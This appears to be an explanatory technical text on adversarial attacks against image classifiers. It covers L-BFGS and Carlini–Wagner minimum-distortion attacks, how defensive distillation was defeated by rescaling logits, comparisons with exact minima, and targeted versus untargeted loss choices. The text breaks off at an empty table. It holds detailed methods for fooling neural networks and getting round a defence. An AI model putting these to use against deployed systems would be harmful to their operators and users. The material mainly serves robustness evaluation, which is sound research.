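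## Targeted search for the smallest perturbation: L-BFGS and its successors

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) chose a wrong label and looked for the smallest perturbation that would make the network output it. The later FGSM and PGD attacks instead work within a fixed limit on the perturbation's size.

### A penalty in place of a constraint

For an image $x$ and a target class $t$, the problem is

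$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{the network answers } t \text{ on } x+\delta, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The first constraint is awkward for an optimiser. The network either answers $t$ or it doesn't, so a failed attempt gives no hint of which way to move. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\min_\delta \; c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta, t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

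Here $L(x+\delta,t) = -\log p_t(x+\delta)$ is the cross-entropy for the target class, which falls as the target's probability rises. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the perturbation's length relative to the loss. The attack solves this problem for many values of $c$ and keeps the shortest perturbation that makes the network predict the target class.

A larger $c$ never gives a longer perturbation. Suppose $\delta_1$ is the best solution for $c_1$ and $\delta_2$ the best for a larger value, $c_2$, and write $L_1$ and $L_2$ for their losses. Each does at least as well as the other under its own $c$:

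$$c_1\|\delta_1\| + L_1 \le c_1\|\delta_2\| + L_2, \qquad c_2\|\delta_2\| + L_2 \le c_2\|\delta_1\| + L_1$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $(c_2 - c_1)(\|\delta_2\| - \|\delta_1\|) \le 0$, so $\|\delta_2\| \le \|\delta_1\|$. If $c$ is very large, the optimal perturbation is zero, so the attack fails. The smallest successful perturbation therefore occurs at the largest $c$ for which the attack still succeeds.

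Szegedy and colleagues describe their line search as looking for the minimum $c$, which is backwards for the formula they print. When $c$ is near zero, the formula barely penalises the perturbation's size, so the attack succeeds with a needlessly large one.

Take an invented case with one direction of movement, in which the target trails the true class by $1 - 5d$ after a move of $d$. The target draws level at $d = 0.2$. Minimising $c\,d + \log(1 + e^{1-5d})$ gives:

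| $c$ | Best $d$ | Reaches the target? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | No |
| 2.5 | 0.20 | Yes (a tie) |
| 1 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | Yes |

The method finds the exact answer here because the loss is convex. Szegedy and colleagues point out that a neural network's loss isn't, so their result is an approximation. The optimiser may stop in a poor local minimum, and even a perfect optimiser can miss the smallest perturbation. For example, the loss might stay at 2.3 until just before $d = 0.2$, drop to 0.69 there as the target class ties for the highest probability, and then fall in a straight line to zero at $d = 0.25$. The objective favours 0.2 over 0.25 only if $c$ is at least 13.8, but with $c$ that large, leaving the image unchanged gives a lower value than either. No value of $c$ selects 0.2, so the attack reports a distortion 25% too large.

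### How L-BFGS minimises the sum

L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno) is a general-purpose minimiser, applied here to the penalised sum $F$, whose gradient with respect to the pixels is $g$. Newton's method would step by $-H^{-1}g$, where $H$ is now the Hessian of $F$, in effect dividing the slope by the curvature. L-BFGS estimates $H^{-1}$ from gradients it has already computed and never computes $H$ itself, so whether the attack counts as second-order depends on the definition.

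After each step the algorithm stores the change in position and the change in gradient:

$$s_k = x_{k+1} - x_k, \qquad y_k = g_{k+1} - g_k$$

With one pixel the idea is simple. If moving by 0.1 changes the slope from $-4$ to $-3$, the slope should reach zero after moving another 0.3. With many pixels, the algorithm requires its approximate inverse Hessian, $B$, to reproduce the latest observation, $B_{k+1}y_k = s_k$. This is the secant condition. Many matrices satisfy it, and BFGS uses

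$$B_{k+1} = V_k^\top B_k V_k + \rho_k s_k s_k^\top, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{1}{y_k^\top s_k}, \quad V_k = I - \rho_k y_k s_k^\top$$

Multiplying $V_k$ by $y_k$ gives zero, so the first term contributes nothing in that direction and the second gives exactly $s_k$. The limited-memory version keeps only the last few pairs and computes the product $Bg$ from them, without ever writing out $B$. Ten pairs for an MNIST image require storing 15,680 numbers, compared with over 600,000 for the whole matrix.

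The search direction is $p_k = -B_k g_k$, and a line search decides how far to go along it. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, gives a version that tries a step length of $\alpha = 1$ first and accepts a step when it meets two conditions:

$$F(x_k + \alpha p_k) \le F(x_k) + \beta' \alpha\, g_k^\top p_k, \qquad \nabla F(x_k + \alpha p_k)^\top p_k \ge \beta\, g_k^\top p_k$$

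with $0 < \beta' < 1/2$ and $\beta' < \beta < 1$. The first demands a real decrease in $F$. The second rules out steps so short that the slope has barely changed, and it also guarantees $y_k^\top s_k > 0$, which keeps the next direction pointing downhill.

Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. When a step would push a pixel past either limit, the box-constrained variant, L-BFGS-B, holds it at that limit and continues optimizing the rest.

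### The 2013 distortions

Szegedy and colleagues reported each distortion as a root mean square, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2 / n}$, which is the L2 norm divided by $\sqrt{n}$. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so $\sqrt{n} = 28$ and a distortion of 0.058 is an L2 norm of about 1.6. The table gives the average distortion at which each network's accuracy on its own training images fell to zero, along with the L2 norm calculated from it.

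| Network | Test error | Average distortion | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid network, FC100-100-10 | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.6 |
| Linear, weight decay $10^{-4}$ | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.7 |
| Sigmoid network, FC200-200-10 | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.8 |
| Autoencoder with softmax layer | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.4 |
| Linear, weight decay $10^{-2}$ | 9.4% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.9 |

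(The names of the sigmoid networks list the units in each layer. Weight decay penalises large weights during training.)

Random noise does far less damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the distortion in the first row, made FC100-100-10 misclassify only 5% of the images. Targeted perturbations with an average distortion of 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, made AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, classify 64 images as ostriches.

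The linear model with the heaviest weight decay needed the largest perturbations, so it would rank first among these networks by distortion alone. But it was also the least accurate, misclassifying a fifth of the unaltered test images.

These figures also can't be compared directly with the error rates that Goodfellow and colleagues got from FGSM on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. An FGSM perturbation at that budget has an L2 length of up to $0.25 \times 28 = 7$, over four times the 1.6 for FC100-100-10. The L-BFGS perturbation may still exceed the FGSM budget, because its largest change to any pixel could be anywhere from 0.058 to 1. An error rate at 0.25 also doesn't show how much smaller the perturbations could have been while still causing errors.

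The networks and images also differed. A proper comparison would run both attacks on the same network and images, find the smallest FGSM step that succeeds on each image, and measure all perturbations in the same norm.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner made a comparison of this kind in 2016, when they introduced a stronger attack on the 2013 problem. Their L2 version solves

$$\min_w \; \Big\|\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1) - x\Big\|_2^2 + c\, f\Big(\tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)\Big), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0\Big)$$

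The function $f$ is a margin loss, which measures how far the target's logit trails the highest other logit and stays at zero once the target leads. Cross-entropy keeps falling after that point as the target becomes more probable, so minimizing it moved the answer from 0.2 to 0.25 in the example above.

In this formula $c$ multiplies the loss instead of the length, so the attack should use the smallest $c$ that succeeds. With a much larger $c$, the first gradient steps follow the steepest decrease in the loss regardless of distance, and the search ends further from the image. In theory such a $c$ would often do equally well, because the loss term vanishes at the target's boundary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with $c$ below 0.1, and that above 1 it always succeeded but with larger perturbations.

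Writing the image as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$ keeps every pixel between 0 and 1 for any $w$, so the attack can use optimisers that don't support bounds on the variables. Carlini and Wagner chose Adam, which adapts the step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent found equally good solutions but took longer.

To compare objective functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$ with 10,000 Adam steps in each, which took 200,000 gradient computations per image and target. The attack usually needs fewer steps, since Adam came within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time.

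Carlini and Wagner tested seven objective functions. With random targets and the tanh variable, cross-entropy always succeeded but left an average distortion about 25% larger than the margin loss did. Three objectives built directly from the softmax probabilities succeeded only about half the time. Carlini and Wagner explain that such an objective is almost flat around the original image and steep near the boundary, so no single $c$ suits the whole search. They apply this explanation to cross-entropy too, but it fits an objective like $0.5 - p_t$ better, because $-\log p_t$ is already steep when $p_t$ is tiny. Cross-entropy may leave larger distortions because it keeps falling after the image crosses the boundary, which rewards further changes to the image.

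The L-infinity version needs one more modification. The gradient of $\|\delta\|_\infty$ affects only the pixel with the largest change, so the optimiser can alternate between two pixels, reducing the change to one while the change to the other grows. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change larger than a threshold $\tau$. They lower $\tau$ by a tenth whenever all the changes are below it, and stop otherwise.

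For the comparison, they searched for the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which FGSM and iterated FGSM reached the target. The table shows average L-infinity distortions for randomly chosen targets, with success rates in brackets. They also tried the easiest and hardest targets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
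| Carlini–Wagner | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |

FGSM performs worse than its averages suggest, because those averages include only the images on which it succeeded. A single step in a fixed direction is poorly suited to reaching a particular class, especially when there are a thousand classes.

Most of the improvement on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from taking more than one step. The new attack improved slightly on iterated FGSM but took about ten times as long. On CIFAR-10 with the easiest target, iterated FGSM found smaller perturbations (0.0078 against 0.0092), although the paper's abstract describes the new attacks as never worse than earlier ones.

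The L2 attack had a clearer lead. On CIFAR-10, its average distortion with the easiest target was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, an earlier attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary.

### Defensive distillation

The new attack mattered most against defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and co-authors had proposed. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

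Defensive distillation trains two networks of the same shape. The first learns with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature $T$, typically 100. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output probabilities at the same temperature. At test time the temperature goes back to 1.

Training at temperature $T$ makes the second network's logits about $T$ times larger, because the network must still produce confident probabilities after dividing them by $T$. Carlini and Wagner measured the average L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) at 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. When the true class's logit exceeds a rival's by 5, the rival gets about $e^{-5} = 0.007$ times the true class's probability. With a margin of 500, the ratio falls to $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient also rounds to zero,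 so L-BFGS stops at its starting point.

None of this makes the images safer. Dividing all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged, so the network gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner got the L-BFGS attack working again just by dividing the logits by $T$ before the softmax, or by switching to the margin loss. (The same division didn't rescue FGSM, and they couldn't explain why.)

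Carlini and Wagner's own attack succeeded on every image and in all three norms they tested. The average L2 distortion for random targets was 2.2 on the distilled MNIST network and 1.76 on the undistilled one. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.60 and 0.33, respectively. They conclude that distillation adds almost no value, which is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distortion nearly doubled. Even so, a distortion of 0.60 spread over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image averages less than three brightness steps per value.

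The temperature experiments are more damaging to the defence. In the original work on MNIST, attack success fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$, which suggested that higher temperatures strengthened the defence. Under the new L2 attack, temperature and average distortion were almost uncorrelated ($-0.05$). Carlini and Wagner also fooled distilled networks without using those networks' gradients. They computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, requiring the target class to score well above the others, and the examples transferred to the distilled networks.

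### Comparing with exact minima

Carlini and colleagues compared the Carlini–Wagner attack with exact minima on their small MNIST network. They used the verifier Reluplex, which can determine whether any image within a given distance of $x$ receives the target label. A binary search over that distance starts with the interval from zero to the Carlini–Wagner distortion and halves it until it is narrower than 0.001. For a starting distortion of 0.042, this takes six queries, though each can run for a very long time.

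The experiments covered ten images with nine targets each, on the ordinary network and on an adversarially trained copy. The table includes only the cases that Reluplex finished. It leaves out L1 on the ordinary network, where Reluplex finished only 6 of 90 cases.

| Network and norm | Finished | Carlini–Wagner | True minimum | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
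| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The unfinished cases could well be worse. On the ordinary network, the attack's average L-infinity distortion was 0.042 for the finished cases but 0.063 for all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish where the perturbations were small.

For comparing networks, the most useful result comes from the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both. Adversarial training raised the true average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The Carlini–Wagner attack alone would have put the rise at 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. The attack overestimated every average, but by about the same proportion on both networks, so the comparison survived. (In 7 of the 35 cases the trained network was easier to fool, with a minimum 12.8% smaller on average.)

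When the attack did badly on an image with one target, it often did badly with the others. For one image of a 9, the true minima on the adversarially trained network were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's results. For most targets, gradient descent had initially moved away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting a short distance towards the true minimum fixed the problem, but starting from a random nearby point didn't help much. An evaluator can't start towards the minimum without already knowing where it is, and restarts provide only random nearby points.

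Later exact solvers still handled only small networks. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports exact solutions of the L1 problem only for the smaller of its MNIST networks.

### The 2024 replication

Bell trained new versions of five of the six MNIST networks and attacked them with L-BFGS, using 300 adversarial examples for each.

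| Network | Distortion, 2013 | Distortion, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FC100-100-10 | 0.058 | 0.086 |
| FC200-200-10 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| Linear, weight decay $10^{-4}$ | 0.062 | 0.123 |
| Linear, weight decay $10^{-2}$ | 0.1 | 0.178 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 0.14 | 0.278 |

Heavier weight decay again went with larger distortions. But every value rose, by between a third and a factor of two, and FC200-200-10 swapped ranks with the most lightly regularised linear model.

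The attack may have searched less well in 2024, or the networks may have been harder to fool. They differed from the 2013 networks. For example, the two with hidden layers had about one percentage point more test error, and Bell normalised the weight penalty differently. Separating the two causes would require running both attack implementations on the same weights. A published distortion is therefore a poor baseline for a new network.

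Bell also ranks the attacks. L-BFGS gives the smallest distortions, iterated FGSM is faster but gives larger ones, and plain FGSM is the least reliable and generally gives the largest. This order is expected, but the ranking is mostly qualitative and the available figures don't test it cleanly. On VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, L-BFGS had an average distortion of 0.0107 over 112 examples, and iterated FGSM averaged 0.0181 on a different set of images.

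PGD also averaged 0.0181 on VGG16, and on AlexNet both iterated FGSM and PGD averaged 0.0188. This close agreement suggests that the figures mainly reflect the budget Bell gave the attacks. L-BFGS minimizes L2 length, whereas these attacks can use their whole L-infinity budget without any penalty for a larger L2 length.

### Searching without a penalty weight

Most of the Carlini–Wagner attack's cost comes from solving the problem again for every value of $c$. Several later attacks do without $c$. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), adjusts a budget as it goes. As *HO-FMN* (2024) describes the method, it begins with no limit on size and alternates between two operations:

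1. Multiply the budget by $1 - \gamma$ if the current image is adversarial, and by $1 + \gamma$ if it isn't.
2. Take a gradient step towards misclassification, keeping the perturbation within the new budget.

Suppose the true minimum is 0.2, the budget has reached 0.3, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. If the gradient steps succeed whenever success is possible, the budget shrinks to 0.27, 0.243, 0.219 and then 0.197. The attack fails at 0.197, so the budget grows to 0.217. Reducing $\gamma$ during the run narrows these swings around 0.2. A single run therefore replaces the whole search over $c$. It can still settle near a boundary that isn't the closest one, because it follows gradients as the other attacks do.

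The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) also searches directly for the smallest perturbation, by projecting onto a linear approximation of the class boundary. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced FAB, found that earlier attacks sometimes drastically overestimated the minimum. Researchers don't have exact minima for large networks, so they compare newer attacks with one another.

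Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, ran 102 attack implementations with the same limit on forward and backward passes. They scored each attack against the best results from the whole pool, using the area under its robustness–perturbation curve:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_{\text{box}} - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{box}} - A_{\text{best}}}$$

$A_{\text{best}}$ is the area under the curve made from the smallest distortion any attack found for each image. $A_{\text{box}}$ is the clean accuracy multiplied by the budget at which that curve reaches zero. A perfect match scores 1.

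The score differs from the percentage error in the distortion. The area under the curve equals the average distortion, as long as none exceeds the largest budget. Suppose clean accuracy is 100%, the largest budget is 4, the best known average is 1.6 and an attack averages 1.8. The attack's score is $(4-1.8)/(4-1.6) = 2.2/2.4$, or 92%, though its average distortion is 12.5% larger than the best known.

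Scionis and colleagues use the same kind of score to build ensembles of minimum-distortion attacks. Their algorithm starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly adds computation where it yields the most improvement per extra pass through the network. Some attacks receive only 100 or 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because running them longer rarely helps.

The L2 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack's score on 12 of 13 defended networks that weren't used to choose the ensembles. It used 4,000 passes per image, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. The L1 ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of the networks with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. The L-infinity ensemble did so on at most 10.

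These comparisons show which attacks find smaller perturbations for a given amount of computation, but not how close those perturbations are to the true minimum. If every attack in the pool misses the same nearby adversarial example, as happened across targets with the digit 9, all of them can score close to 1 even though their perturbations are far larger than the minimum.

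## Targeted or untargeted: the attacker's goal and the loss function

The L-BFGS and Carlini–Wagner attacks seek misclassification as one chosen wrong class, whereas FGSM and PGD in their usual form seek any misclassification. The two goals give different measurements of the same network and lead to different searches. Targeting each wrong class in turn often finds errors that an untargeted search misses.

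### How the two measures relate

Write $d_t(x)$ for an image's minimum distortion with target $t$. The untargeted minimum distortion is the smallest of these,

$$d^*(x) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t(x)$$

and an untargeted adversarial example exists within a budget exactly when a targeted one exists for at least one class. With perfect searches, then, it makes no difference whether an evaluator runs one untargeted attack or a targeted attack on every wrong class.

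An attack that tries only one target class overstates robustness to misclassification in general unless it picks the easiest class. Suppose every image has exactly one wrong class within reach, so true robust accuracy is zero. With $k$ classes, a perfect attack that draws its target at random from the wrong classes picks the reachable one with probability $1/(k-1)$. Measured robust accuracy would then be 88.9% on average with ten classes and 99.9% with a thousand.

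Carlini and Wagner handled this by reporting three distortions. The average case uses a random wrong class for each image, the best case attacks every wrong class and keeps the easiest, and the worst case keeps the hardest. Only the best case estimates $d^*$. They saw a direct untargeted attack as a cheaper and often less accurate substitute for it. Their own attacks gave these average distortions:

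| Dataset and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Under L2, attacking a random target class instead of the easiest one (the best case) makes the CIFAR-10 network look almost twice as robust to arbitrary error, and the ImageNet network three times as robust. For ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner approximated the best and worst cases with 100 randomly sampled targets. That sample has only about a one in ten chance of including an image's easiest class, so even the best-case ImageNet figures may be too high.

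The choice of target matters more for a weak attack. On both MNIST and ImageNet, FGSM succeeded on every image when given the easiest target and on none when given the hardest. With random targets, its success rate was 42% on MNIST and 2% on ImageNet.

### A linear example with three classes

Real searches are imperfect, and a very small example shows how an untargeted one can fail. A linear classifier has a single input $x$, whose original value is 0, and the budget is 0.6. Class 1 is the true class, and its margins over the other two are

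$$m_2(x) = 1 + x, \qquad m_3(x) = 3 - 6x$$

Class 2 has the second-highest score at the start, but it doesn't tie with the initial top class until $x = -1$, which is outside the budget. Class 3 starts with a lower score than class 2 but ties with the initial top class at $x = 0.5$, which is within the budget. So $d_2 = 1$, $d_3 = 0.5$, and the input isn't robust.

The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-(1+x)} + e^{-(3-6x)})$, and its slope has the same sign as

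$$6e^{-(3-6x)} - e^{-(1+x)}$$

At $x = 0$ this is $0.299 - 0.368 = -0.069$, so the loss rises towards class 2. FGSM steps to $x = -0.6$, where the margins are 0.4 and 6.6 and the classification is still correct. PGD started at $x = 0$ also moves to $x = -0.6$ and stays there. An attack targeted at class 3 lowers the margin $3 - 6x$, which decreases steadily as $x$ increases, so a single step reaches $x = 0.6$, where the margin is $-0.6$ and the attack succeeds.

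A random start helps PGD. The slope of the loss changes sign at $x = (2 - \ln 6)/7 \approx 0.030$, so with small steps, runs that start above that point move to 0.6 and succeed, while those that start below it end at $-0.6$ and fail. A uniform random start succeeds with probability $(0.6 - 0.030)/1.2$, or about 47.5%. Five restarts raise this to about 96%. Running two targeted attacks, one for each wrong class, succeeds every time.

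The same thing happens in any linear classifier. Its untargeted loss is convex, so it can have several separate peaks at the edges of the allowed region, and gradient ascent climbs whichever one the starting point leads to. Each difference $z_t - z_y$ is linear and has no false peaks. The two maximisations can also swap places:

$$\max_\delta \max_{t \neq y} \, (z_t - z_y) = \max_{t \neq y} \max_\delta \, (z_t - z_y)$$

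Solving the right-hand side one class at a time therefore finds the worst perturbation. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) proves this for linear models and any convex set of allowed perturbations. The attack needs at most $k - 1$ runs.

They also measured how often the untargeted search fails, by drawing a million random three-class linear classifiers with one input and giving untargeted PGD two random starts on each. PGD found an adversarial example in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. It always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, but succeeded in only 92.39% of cases when just one was. A good classifier leaves few wrong classes within reach, so if this result carries over to deep networks, untargeted PGD will make the more robust network look better than it is in a comparison.

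### Vanishing gradients

Even a search heading for the right class needs a usable gradient, and cross-entropy may not provide one when the network is very confident. Its gradient has the same form as for a linear model:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, (\nabla_x z_j - \nabla_x z_y)$$

Every term contains a rival's probability, so the whole gradient shrinks as the true class's probability approaches 1.

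A small gradient harms FGSM and PGD only through rounding, because both attacks use just the gradient's sign. In 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so if one wrong class scores far above the other wrong classes, $p_y$ rounds to exactly 1 once the margin passes about 17. Code that computes the coefficient of $\nabla_x z_y$ as $p_y - 1$ then gets zero, and the gradient loses the term that lowers the true class's score. At much larger margins, such as those of distilled networks, the remaining terms round to zero too.

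Ordinary training can also produce margins large enough to hinder gradient-based attacks. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan trained a small CIFAR-10 network without regularisation and attacked it with FGSM at 8/255. On images where the attack succeeded, the top logit exceeded the next by 7.20 on average. Where it failed, the average gap was 18.73 and the gradient was about 60 times smaller.

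Dividing the logits by a constant $T$, which made L-BFGS effective again on distilled networks, can help here too. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and co-authors. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and 100 steps of PGD were ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate measurement.

Rescaling also changes the gradient's direction, because it changes the probabilities that weight each class. In the three-class example, the share of random starts from which PGD succeeds depends heavily on what it maximises:

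| Quantity PGD maximises | Random starts that succeed |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, logits doubled | 36.9% |
| Cross-entropy | 47.5% |
| Cross-entropy, logits halved | 68.9% |
| Cross-entropy, logits divided by 10 | 100% |
| Margin loss | 26.2% |
| $z_3 - z_1$ (targeted at class 3) | 100% |

The classifier gives the same answers in every row. Dividing the logits by $T$ evens out the probabilities, so the steep slope towards class 3 gets more weight. This won't always help, because on a network with a thousand classes, a large $T$ spreads the weight over hundreds of classes that no allowed perturbation can reach.

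### Losses built from logits

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner used in targeted form, avoids probabilities altogether. Its untargeted version is

$$\max_{j \neq y} z_j(x) - z_y(x)$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the answer is wrong, and its gradient doesn't shrink as the network grows more confident. But it considers only the wrong class that currently scores highest. That is why it does worst in the example, where an attack using it moves toward class 3 only from starting points above $x = 2/7$.

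The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so a defence could in principle use extreme scaling to mask its gradients. Croce and Hein proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss to remove that dependence:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j \neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge \dots$ are the logits in decreasing order. If the true class has a logit of 10 and its closest rivals have 8 and 5, the loss is $-2/5 = -0.4$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at $-0.4$, whereas the margin loss goes from $-2$ to $-200$.

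The version for a target class $t$ needs a different denominator:

$$\text{Targeted-DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

With the original denominator, a target in third place would give a loss of exactly $-1$ whatever the logits were, so the gradient would be zero. The untargeted loss requires at least three classes, and the targeted loss requires at least four.

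Croce and Hein compared the losses on the 43 L-infinity networks they had used to test step sizes. Under Auto-PGD, average accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. Changing the loss affected accuracy far more than moving from fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD. DLR was the more reliable of the two logit losses. On individual networks, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

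Those averages include defences that mislead gradient attacks, which enlarges the differences. Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy and the margin loss do about equally well on most networks. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that the margin loss was the most reliable on average, though it sometimes did worse than cross-entropy. Switching losses during a run worked better than using one throughout. Combining cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by a further 1.05 points on average, and combining it with DLR by 1.39 points.

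### Which wrong class to aim at

Choosing a target also avoids the vanishing gradient. When the network is confident in $y$, the gradient of $\log p_t$ is close to $\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y$, which is not multiplied by a tiny probability. Lee and Chandrakasan compared targeting with rescaling on their small CIFAR-10 network, whose clean accuracy was 84.75%. They ran each modified attack only on images where the plain attack had failed, and gave plain PGD extra random starts to keep the number of attempts equal. The table shows the remaining accuracy, in per cent.

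| Attack and budget | Plain | Logits ÷ 10 | Logits ÷ 100 | Random target | Least likely target | Runner-up target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L-infinity 4/255 | 19.50 | 13.77 | 15.38 | 14.59 | 17.62 | 10.79 |
| FGSM, L-infinity 8/255 | 14.04 | 3.51 | 4.51 | 4.20 | 6.52 | 3.08 |
| PGD, L-infinity 4/255 | 2.55 | 2.06 | 2.26 | 2.03 | 2.67 | 1.68 |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 6.67 | 5.06 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 6.85 | 3.83 |
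| PGD, L2 1.0 | 3.82 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.03 |

The runner-up class was the best target in every row. The least likely class, which Kurakin and co-authors had also used as a target, was the worst, and in two rows it helped less than extra random starts. Any error counts as success for all of these attacks, so aiming for a distant class only makes success harder.

Changing the target lowered accuracy by the most percentage points under FGSM, because FGSM had missed the most adversarial examples. PGD can recover from a poor first gradient, but not on every network. On a version of the same architecture with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, targeting the runner-up class cut accuracy under PGD at 4/255 from 6.26% to 0.10%.

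The runner-up is only a good guess, and in the three-class example it is the wrong one. The minimum-distortion formula for logistic regression also gives the distance to each class $t$ in a linear model with several classes:

$$d_t = \frac{m_t}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y\|_1}$$

In the example, class 2 has a margin of 1 and class 3 has a margin of 3, but the slope towards class 3 is six times as steep, so class 3 is nearer. Ranking targets by the ratio of margin to slope takes a separate gradient for each class, so with ten classes it's simpler to attack them all.

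### MultiTargeted PGD

Gowal and colleagues turned this into an untargeted attack called MultiTargeted PGD. Each run maximises $z_t - z_y$ for one wrong class $t$, and the next run uses another. A run succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, not just $t$. To save computation, the attack can cover only the $T$ wrong classes with the highest logits.

In the comparison below, both methods compute the same number of gradients. The researchers tuned untargeted PGD separately for each network but used the same setting for MultiTargeted on all of them. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it survived both attacks and a third that combined their objectives.

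| Network and budget | Gradients per image | Untargeted PGD | MultiTargeted | All three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 1,800,000 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 180,000 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| Zhang and co-authors, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 180,000 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

MultiTargeted did better by about half a point on the CIFAR-10 networks and slightly worse on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference to how linear the networks are near the test images. They collected logit gradients at random points around each image and found that the CIFAR-10 networks were almost linear there, as the proof assumes. The MNIST network wasn't, so extra restarts on a single loss helped more than changing the target. On a smaller, more linear MNIST network, MultiTargeted again did better.

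MultiTargeted's gains over untargeted PGD are small, but more computation wouldn't have let untargeted PGD match them. On CIFAR-10, additional restarts barely improved untargeted PGD, and MultiTargeted with one restart per class beat untargeted PGD with hundreds of restarts. This fits the linear picture, in which very few random starts lead to an adversarial example for some images.

### A newer loss, tested on stronger networks

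Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared losses on 29 of the highest-ranked networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for adversarial robustness. They proposed the probability margin, $p_t - p_y$, where $t$ is the most likely wrong class at the current point. Its gradient mixes the untargeted and targeted objectives:

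$$\nabla_x (p_t - p_y) = p_y \nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_t \nabla_x \log p_t$$

The accuracies below are for 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The network names come from the paper.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
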